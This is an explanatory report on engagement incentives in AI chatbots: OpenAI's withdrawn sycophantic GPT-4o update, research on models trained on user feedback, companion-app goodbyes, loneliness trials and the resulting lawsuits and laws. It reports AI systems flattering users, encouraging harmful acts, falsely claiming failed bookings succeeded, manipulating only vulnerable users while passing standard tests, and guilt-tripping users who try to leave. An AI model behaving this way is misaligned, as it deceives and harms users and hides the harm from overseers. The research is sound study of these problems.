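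The Commission estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. The estimate, about €30 for each person in the EU, covers subscriptions, games and deceptive design as well as addictive features. The proposal would allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. Before it becomes law, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it came into force.

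### How much use is compulsive

Critics say nobody has defined the line companies must not cross. The American technology think tank ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a "made-up category". It points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and says the Commission cited no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. It also argues that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover any engaging book or television programme.

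ITIF is right about the diagnosis and that an experiment on viewing time does not prove addiction. But the Digital Services Act covers serious harm to well-being in general, with or without a diagnosis, so a feature that kept a million children awake could pose a systemic risk even if no doctor would diagnose any of them with addiction. The comparison with books is weaker, because a novel does not measure each reader's reactions and adapt to keep them reading. Television is a closer comparison, since autoplay works in much the same way on Netflix as on TikTok.

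The lack of a threshold is a bigger problem under Article 35 than under Article 34. A company can study night-time use without knowing how much is too much, but it cannot tell whether its measures are effective unless it knows what they must achieve. A prompt that cuts use by 1.4% has probably failed, but the Act does not specify whether stronger breaks that cut it by 15% would be enough. American negligence law is also vague about what counts as reasonable care, but a jury decides between two opposing sides. Under the Act, the Commission investigates the company, judges it and sets the fine, and the EU's courts review its decision only afterwards.

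A list of features would give companies more certainty. AK Europa describes a study for the Austrian Chamber of Labour that classifies the addictive features of TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. However, a list would treat autoplay the same whether it plays the next lesson in a language course or a hundred more clips at two in the morning. A limit based on hours would apply to an enthusiast who values every minute but miss a child who uses an app for 40 minutes when she should be asleep.

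Allcott and colleagues' test, whether people would choose in advance not to have a feature, comes closer to the real complaint. Data on how many people use the off switch could supply the evidence, but the result would depend on how companies offered it. Imagine that 600 of 1,000 users would turn autoplay off if the app asked them before they started watching. If autoplay is on by default and the switch is hidden in a menu, perhaps 50 will find it and turn autoplay off, and the company can report that 95% of its users keep the feature. Asking every user to choose, with neither answer preselected, would give regulators a much better measure of how many people want it.

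## The ChatGPT update that rewarded user approval

Tuning a chatbot for user approval changes what it tells people, because a chatbot writes its own answers rather than ranking other people's posts as a feed does. OpenAI did this by accident in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered and agreed with people so readily that the company withdrew the update within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than accuracy or the users' interests warrant.

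### Four days in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

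OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, which the model supplied.

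The update had been through OpenAI's usual checks before its release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on trials by expert testers | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

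OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite a vague warning from testers. The testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But OpenAI says that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". In product safety terms, the company had foreseen the danger but had no test for it.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release if the model behaves badly, even when A/B tests look good.

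### Two answers and two sets of weights

In the last stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and a scoring system rates them. Training then adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings often come from a reward model, a separate program that predicts how people would judge an answer.

OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. It gives each signal a weight, much as Facebook gave points to comments and likes. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

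A man who has ignored his sister's calls for a month because she forgot his birthday might ask whether he was right. A candid answer would be that his hurt is understandable but a month of silence is out of proportion. A flattering answer would be praise for setting a boundary. The scores and weights below are invented.

| | Weight before | Weight after | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
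| Primary signal | 65% | 55% | 8 | 5 |
| User approval | 35% | 45% | 5 | 9 |
| **Total before** | | | 6.95 | 6.40 |
| **Total after** | | | 6.65 | 6.80 |

The candid answer still scores three points higher on the primary signal, but the flattering one now has the higher total. Training will therefore make flattering answers more common in this and similar conversations. The flattering answer has the higher total whenever user approval has more than about 43% of the weight.

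This also shows how several harmless changes can combine to cause harm. If two engineers each move five points of weight to user approval, either change alone takes it to 40%, where the candid answer still wins by 6.8 to 6.6. Testing each change separately would therefore miss the problem. OpenAI similarly reports that its changes had looked beneficial individually but may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined.

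A thumbs-up is a proxy with much the same weakness as a click. The man gives it seconds after reading the answer, before he knows how his sister will take another month of silence. In its first statement, which a user copied to its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI concedes that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Dropping the signal altogether would lose useful information, though, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

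OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no weights, and it did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fault came from that signal. (It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.)

### Training on simulated users

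Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested how far this kind of training can change a model's behaviour. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated answers and away from the worst-rated, then repeated the process with the new version.

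They set up four kinds of conversation in which a bad answer could earn a good rating.

| Conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage the user |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something risky | Leave out the drawbacks |
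| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded it. This is unrealistic for the therapy chats, since many real people would resent a therapist who encouraged their drug use. So the researchers repeated that test with only 2% of users open to manipulation. Their background notes suggested they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the notes for the other users described independent people. The trained model encouraged the 2% in their harmful wishes and gave everyone else suitable advice.

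No one programmed the model to look for vulnerable people. Treating the two groups differently earned the most approval overall, and the conversations contained enough clues to tell them apart. Two percent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people.

Average scores hide this sort of harm. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, about 20 would involve a vulnerable user, so a model that harmed all of them and no one else would still behave well 98% of the time. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the harm either, as the model trained with 2% vulnerable users got the same scores on these tests as it had before training.

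Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, with mixed results. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

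The researchers simulated the experiment's users and wrote in their vulnerabilities, so the experiment shows what the incentive can produce but not how often it does so in products. The result held when the researchers no longer told the model that these users were gullible, and larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

Evidence from real people supports part of the finding. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others, from about the same time, in which training on human evaluators' ratings taught models to persuade the evaluators that wrong answers were right. The GPT-4o update suggested that users' ratings can also increase flattery in a live product. That flattery was broad and obvious, and users complained at once. OpenAI has not reported any sign that its model singled out vulnerable people, but most users would not see such targeting and so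 would have no reason to complain.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Milder sycophancy was common before the April update and continued after it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do and, where possible, compared the models' approval rates with people's.

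| Material | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as faking a signature | No comparison | 47% |

The study's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. That seems to be the average of differences of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, so it understates the relative difference on ordinary advice, where models approved more than twice as often as people. According to The Decoder, approval rates on those requests were 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate, depending on the model.

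These percentages count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, that was fewer than a third of the answers to requests for advice. The figure for people in the second row is 0% because the researchers kept only posts where the top comment condemned the author. They found the same pattern when they counted the answers differently or used judgements from paid online workers.

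In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Even before the update that caused the scandal, then, OpenAI's model approved of users far more than people did. The 11 also included GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than three months after withdrawing the update, so the ordinary tendency persisted after the rollback removed an extreme case of it.

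The tests all took place between March and August 2025, and none covers the models that companies were selling in late 2026. Newer models might do better, since OpenAI and others have had a reason to work on the problem, but these figures do not cover them. The researchers have published their data and code, so an outsider could run the same test on a current model.

They also ran three experiments on the effects of such advice, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

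| Effect of the flattering replies, compared with the critical ones | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

In the real conflicts, the differences on a seven-point scale were 1.04 points for being in the right and 0.49 points for making amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

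The comparison chatbot was critical rather than neutral, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault. A person who did nothing wrong is not worse off for being less willing to apologise, and a chatbot that insisted on an apology would be giving bad advice. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because outsiders had agreed on who was wrong. All three experiments measured intentions after a single session, so it is unknown whether people repaired their relationships afterwards.

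Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many mistook the flattery for a fair verdict and described the chatbot as "objective" or "honest". The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may have made it easier to overlook. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI system lowered their opinion of the advice but did not reduce its effect on them.

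Asking users what they want might improve Twitter's feed, but the people in Cheng's experiments endorsed the flattery when asked. So a company that replaced thumbs-up data with a survey about the quality of each answer would probably get more sycophancy.

### Why OpenAI might not want longer chats

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* reports on an earlier post in which the company said it wanted people to use ChatGPT only when it helps.

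A commercial reason to believe this is that every chatbot answer uses costly computing power, unlike another minute of scrolling. OpenAI lets free users avoid adverts if they accept fewer messages a day (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*), which makes sense only if messages cost the company money.

A subscriber who pays a fixed fee is therefore most profitable if they stay for years and send few messages. All the numbers in the table are invented. The subscription costs $20 a month, and each message costs the company one cent. As in the earlier subscription example, 5% of ordinary customers cancel each month but only 4% of the more attached ones do.

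| Subscriber | Messages a month | Monthly profit | Average stay | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 300 | $17 | 20 months | $340 |
| Chats twice as much and stays longer | 600 | $14 | 25 months | $350 |
| Chats no more, but likes the answers and stays longer | 300 | $17 | 25 months | $425 |

Doubling the customer's use barely raises profit, because computing costs take up nearly all of the gain. Pleasing the customer without lengthening the chats raises profit by a quarter. So OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still profit from flattery. Approval is also a form of engagement, and the April 2025 update went wrong by rewarding approval, not time spent. OpenAI also looks at usage patterns in its A/B tests, according to its account of the update, so use has some influence on which models it releases.

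The incentive to win users' approval has limits. OpenAI withdrew a model within four days of releasing it, even though test users had liked it, whereas Facebook delayed reducing the weight it gave to angry reactions for more than a year. Blatant flattery embarrasses a company and can drive customers away. The milder flattery that Cheng and colleagues measured is more likely to be profitable, because users mistake it for good advice.

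### Adverts below the answers

OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States in February 2026. Labelled adverts now appear below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription at $8 a month in America. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that Plus, Pro and Business subscribers see no adverts, and neither do users the company identifies as under 18. By October the programme had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

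One system writes the answer and another picks the advert. The second system searches for adverts that match the conversation, and a language model also reads the chat and suggests candidates. If the user has left personalisation on, the system can also use other parts of their ChatGPT history. Advertisers do not see the conversations.

The candidates then compete in an auction based on both relevance and price. OpenAI has not published the formula, but in a standard auction like this, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. For example, a hotel that bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.5 scores 2.0. A walking-tour company that bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8 scores 2.4, so it wins and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 a click.

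Advertisers can pay for views, but AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes* reports that by June they spent most of their money on clicks. This weakens the link between how long someone uses ChatGPT and how much advertising revenue they bring in. Dave Dugan, OpenAI's head of advertising, said that about 20% of users' questions have direct commercial intent. Someone who asks once which tent to buy may bring in more than someone who talks about their loneliness until three in the morning. OpenAI says it keeps adverts away from mental health topics, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes safeguards meant to keep them out of emotionally vulnerable conversations more broadly. If those safeguards work, the lonely user's conversation earns no advertising revenue but still costs OpenAI money to run.

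Dugan, who spent more than 12 years at Meta, told reporters that people are "not coming to ChatGPT to scroll". Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, said the company was moving "from the attention economy to the intelligence economy". Both have a product to sell, but the difference they describe is real for now.

OpenAI's advertising revenue is also still small. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at an annual rate of $1 billion in August, when more than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. That is less than $1 a year per weekly user, whereas Meta earns about $66 a year from each person who uses its apps on an average day. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI was bringing in outside firms to find more advertisers. As long as OpenAI has ad space it cannot sell, longer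 chats add little to its advertising revenue.

Growth could change this. AdExchanger says OpenAI has reportedly told investors to expect $100 billion in revenue within four years, and compares that figure with Meta's advertising business. If all of it had to come from adverts, OpenAI's advertising revenue would have to rise a hundredfold. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, so that would be about $83 per user a year, more than Meta now earns per user. OpenAI would need people to bring it many more of their decisions and to trust its answers enough to act on them.

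Keeping the advertising system separate from the answers stops advertisers from buying recommendations, but OpenAI could still release whichever model brings people back most often, which would raise advertising revenue without any advert influencing an answer. Outsiders can study the adverts, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees them. But outsiders cannot see how OpenAI weights the reward signals or the results that decide whether a model is released.

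OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test in September 2026 of Sponsored Agents, a newer format in which a person who clicks on an advert can chat with an agent that a business has paid for. If a shopper asks a clothing seller's agent whether an expensive coat suits her, the seller has an obvious financial reason to want the agent to say yes.

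## Companion chatbots that discourage users from leaving

Companion chatbots, such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai, are AI systems that hold ongoing personal conversations with users as a friend, partner or fictional character. OpenAI can make more money from a contented subscriber who sends few messages than from one who sends many, but a companion app has little to sell apart from the conversation. Most of these apps charge for subscriptions or extras and some carry adverts, so their owners have good reason to keep users talking when they are about to leave.

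### Replies to a goodbye

Most people leave an app by closing it, but some users of companion chatbots say goodbye first, so the software can detect that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in about 12% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and 23% of those on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

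The researchers then tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers checked each reply for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, pleading or a hint that the user would miss something.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
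| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish. With Flourish included, the average is 31%.

On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a user who chats with a jealous vampire may want the drama of a clinging reply. That is a weaker excuse for Replika, which presents itself as a single caring companion. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or neither. Flourish, which belongs to a company with a legally stated public purpose, shows that a companion app can let users leave politely.

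### Curiosity, anger and the intention to quit

To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated their intention to stop using it.

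| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint about an unanswered question | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
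| Plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The researchers report that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because people sent almost nothing after a neutral farewell. In absolute terms, the hint produced about three extra messages and kept people for 82 more seconds. The participants also said goodbye because they were told to, so they may have had no other reason to leave.

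Those who received the hint were curious, and some of the others wrote back because they were angry. Greater enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite. One participant read a message in which the chatbot grabbed their arm, then offered to talk again after 8 p.m.

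Angering users can drive them away. The pretended grab, the plea and the complaint all raised people's intention to quit, by 14 to 28 points. The hint, which was by far the most effective way to keep people talking, did not raise it. A company that tested these replies on its users would probably drop the grab and keep the hint. However, the ratings come from people who read a single exchange, and users might tire of a chatbot that hints every night that it has one more thing to say.

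### Selecting the reply that keeps people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023), a paper by Chai's developers, shows how a company can optimise a companion chatbot directly for engagement.

1. They trained a language model on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made its replies dull.
2. They trained a reward model to predict from past chats whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The users' own behaviour supplied the labels, so nobody had to rate the replies by hand.
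3. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement.

The developers also tried a reward model that predicted whether the user would press the button asking for a different reply. They compared the versions over 30 days, giving each one its own group of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
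|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' account of "moreish" products. Chai's combined version was the most effective at bringing people back, but the developers did not measure whether anyone was better off.

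This kind of selection could produce manipulative goodbyes without anyone intending them. Suppose that one in ten of the replies a chatbot might write to a farewell contains a hook, and that the reward model always prefers hooks because people answer them. If the app picks from four replies, the chance that at least one has a hook is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Chai also tried choosing from 16 replies, for which the chance is 81%. Yet among the five commercial apps in the 2025 audit, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes. The company may have changed its methods by then, or its reward model may never have given higher scores to replies with hooks.

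Researchers have better evidence on how chatbots now behave than on how companies train them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 general-purpose and other leading models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they sought a relationship with the user, for example by claiming feelings or personal experiences. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

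### Heavy users and lonely people

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI reported the best-known trial of chatbot use and loneliness in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

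People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But the researchers did not assign how long people chatted, so this is only a correlation. Lonely people may use chatbots more.

Comparing heavy chatbot users with other people can be misleading, because heavy users could be lonelier even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. In an invented group of 200 people, half are lonely. If 30 of the lonely people and 10 of the others become heavy users, 75% of heavy users are lonely, compared with 44% of everyone else. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes much of this problem but not all of it, because someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both become lonelier and use the chatbot more.

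The results of the randomised comparisons were milder. People who had the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people who typed. For a given amount of use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but that comparison is imperfect too, because the voice itself changed how long people talked. Discussing personal topics made people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than choosing their own topics did. Average loneliness fell a little over the month, but every participant used a chatbot, so the fall could be due to the season or the passing of time.

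In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year to test whether chatbot use precedes loneliness or follows it. When people used social chatbots more, they later reported feeling more isolated, as measured by a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, they found only the reverse pattern, in which people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. The evidence for harm therefore depends on which measure is used, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

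Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Intense users tended to remain so, and those who did had slightly lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with other people in person. That explanation is plausible, but the second survey measured chatbot use, personal contact and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may instead have been avoiding their friends and turning to the app. About a quarter of those who answered again had stopped using Character.AI.

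### Turning the warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues came much closer than most social media research to isolating the effect of how a company tunes its product. They adjusted the internal workings of a Meta model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly, and randomly assigned one to each of 2,028 British adults. All participants were asked to talk to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, so any differences between the groups came from the chatbot's manner.

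In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Over the month, however, people with a friendly version felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they finished with a stronger wish to seek AI companionship in future. Friendliness had no detectable effect on their emotional health or social lives.

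Gunschera and colleagues looked for a pattern of liking something less while wanting it more in TikTok users, but did not find it. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23% of their participants. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person would show it.

These are early signs, well short of a diagnosis of addiction. The trial measured wanting by how sad people felt at parting from the chatbot, and this sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access for good. A person can be sad to finish a novel without being hooked on it. The trial also studied ordinary adults having short daily chats, so it could have missed serious harm to a few heavy users.

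A company that trains a chatbot on ratings given after one conversation will overestimate how much people like a friendly chatbot after a month. Users were most attached to a moderately friendly version, and the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level of friendliness.

Another trial found less cause for concern. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing word games. The two groups' social health did not differ significantly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that, four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika.

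### Relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots can also help users. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by the goodbye study's researchers and Stefano Puntoni, compared a session with a companion to talking to a person, watching videos and doing nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and it continued to help over a week of daily use. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. These self-reports cannot establish what would have happened without the app, but they are a strong reason not to treat companion chatbots as worthless.

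The benefit may not last, or may be smaller than that of other kinds of help. Kirk and colleagues found that friendly chatbots lifted people's mood just after a conversation, but the effect shrank over the month. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* discusses an experiment in which texting a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more over time than a highly supportive chatbot did, though that comparison is only useful to people who have someone to text.

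*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, finds stronger evidence for chatbots that deliver structured therapy than for open-ended companions. It also notes that researchers have documented dependence and social withdrawal in some groups of users but cannot yet say how common these problems are.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major American case over a companion chatbot concerned Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy who started using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after turning 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, his mental health then declined severely. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, which had ties to the business. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports her claim that the app manipulated users with characters that posed as real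 people, and even as lovers.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app had contributed to his death.

The judge held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The complaint that the company let a 14-year-old join without checking his age is about the app, whereas a complaint about one sentence from a character is about an expression. A manipulative message sent when a user tries to leave is harder to classify, because it is an expression that may result from how the company chooses replies.

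The company also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. It compared its characters to those in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, as MTSU's Free Speech Center reports.

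FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary by an American free speech group, calls her analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some force, because a chatbot's story is made of words and a reader may value it whoever or whatever wrote it. This makes the free speech argument stronger for chatbots than for ranked feeds, where Judge Davila found no message. But the argument does little to protect a company from having to check ages or interrupt long sessions, since neither changes what the chatbot writes. Section 230 is also a weaker defence for chatbots than for social media, because the company's own model writes the replies.

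In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, letting the chatbot remember past chats made it no more appealing, which gives some reason to doubt that memory keeps people attached. However, the participants were adults, and such a record raises privacy concerns regardless.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury considered causation, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling. By then Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats.

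*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, after the lawsuits and serious difficulty in raising revenue. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 20,000 queries a second for the company, so enormous engagement did not guarantee a working business. Bankruptcy also makes lawsuits a less reliable way to make start-ups careful, because injured people have to compete with the company's other creditors for whatever money is left.

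### The lawsuits against OpenAI

General-purpose chatbots face similar claims, partly because many people use them as companions. In the British trial, 68% of those who had turned to AI for company or emotional support had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used a dedicated companion chatbot.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful guidance and drew him away from people who could have helped, and that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence. Their claims include design defect, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

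The same month, another group and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which also represented K.G.M., filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned deaths by suicide and three concerned people who said the chatbot had caused them severe psychological harm. The plaintiffs blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy, among other things.

Lawsuits over companion chatbots have much better evidence of what the product did than lawsuits over feeds, because the chats survive word for word. The transcripts can help either side, since the same one may contain both a dangerous answer and dozens of suggestions to call a helpline. Neither proves what would have happened without the chatbot.

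### What the new laws require

New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. At the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, companies must also remind users that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and on telling users they are talking to an AI. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to keep sexual material out of the chat. People injured by a violation can sue.

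The break reminder is the only part of SB 243 aimed at how long people stay, and it is weak. The heaviest user in Fang's trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day and would never have seen it. Some users outside the trial talk for far longer, but a similar prompt on TikTok barely reduced teenagers' use.

An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging greater use. California's legislators removed that provision before they passed the bill. It could have covered both the manipulative goodbyes and Chai's method of choosing replies, but its wording was very broad. Almost any improvement to a chatbot encourages people to use it more, so a judge would have struggled to distinguish manipulative features from those that simply made the chatbot better.

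In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they make money from user engagement and how they test their chatbots for harm to children. The agency can demand this information for research without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could reveal how companies train their companion chatbots, which outside researchers cannot see.

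In September 2026, California followed SB 243 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. This closes a gap in SB 243, which let companies avoid some duties by not knowing how old their users were.

The package of laws that Governor Newsom signed that day also limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Unlike a limit on scrolling, a limit on chats could cut a child off while they are describing a crisis. A limit alone also would not stop an app from sending pleas to stay when a child tries to leave after ten minutes.
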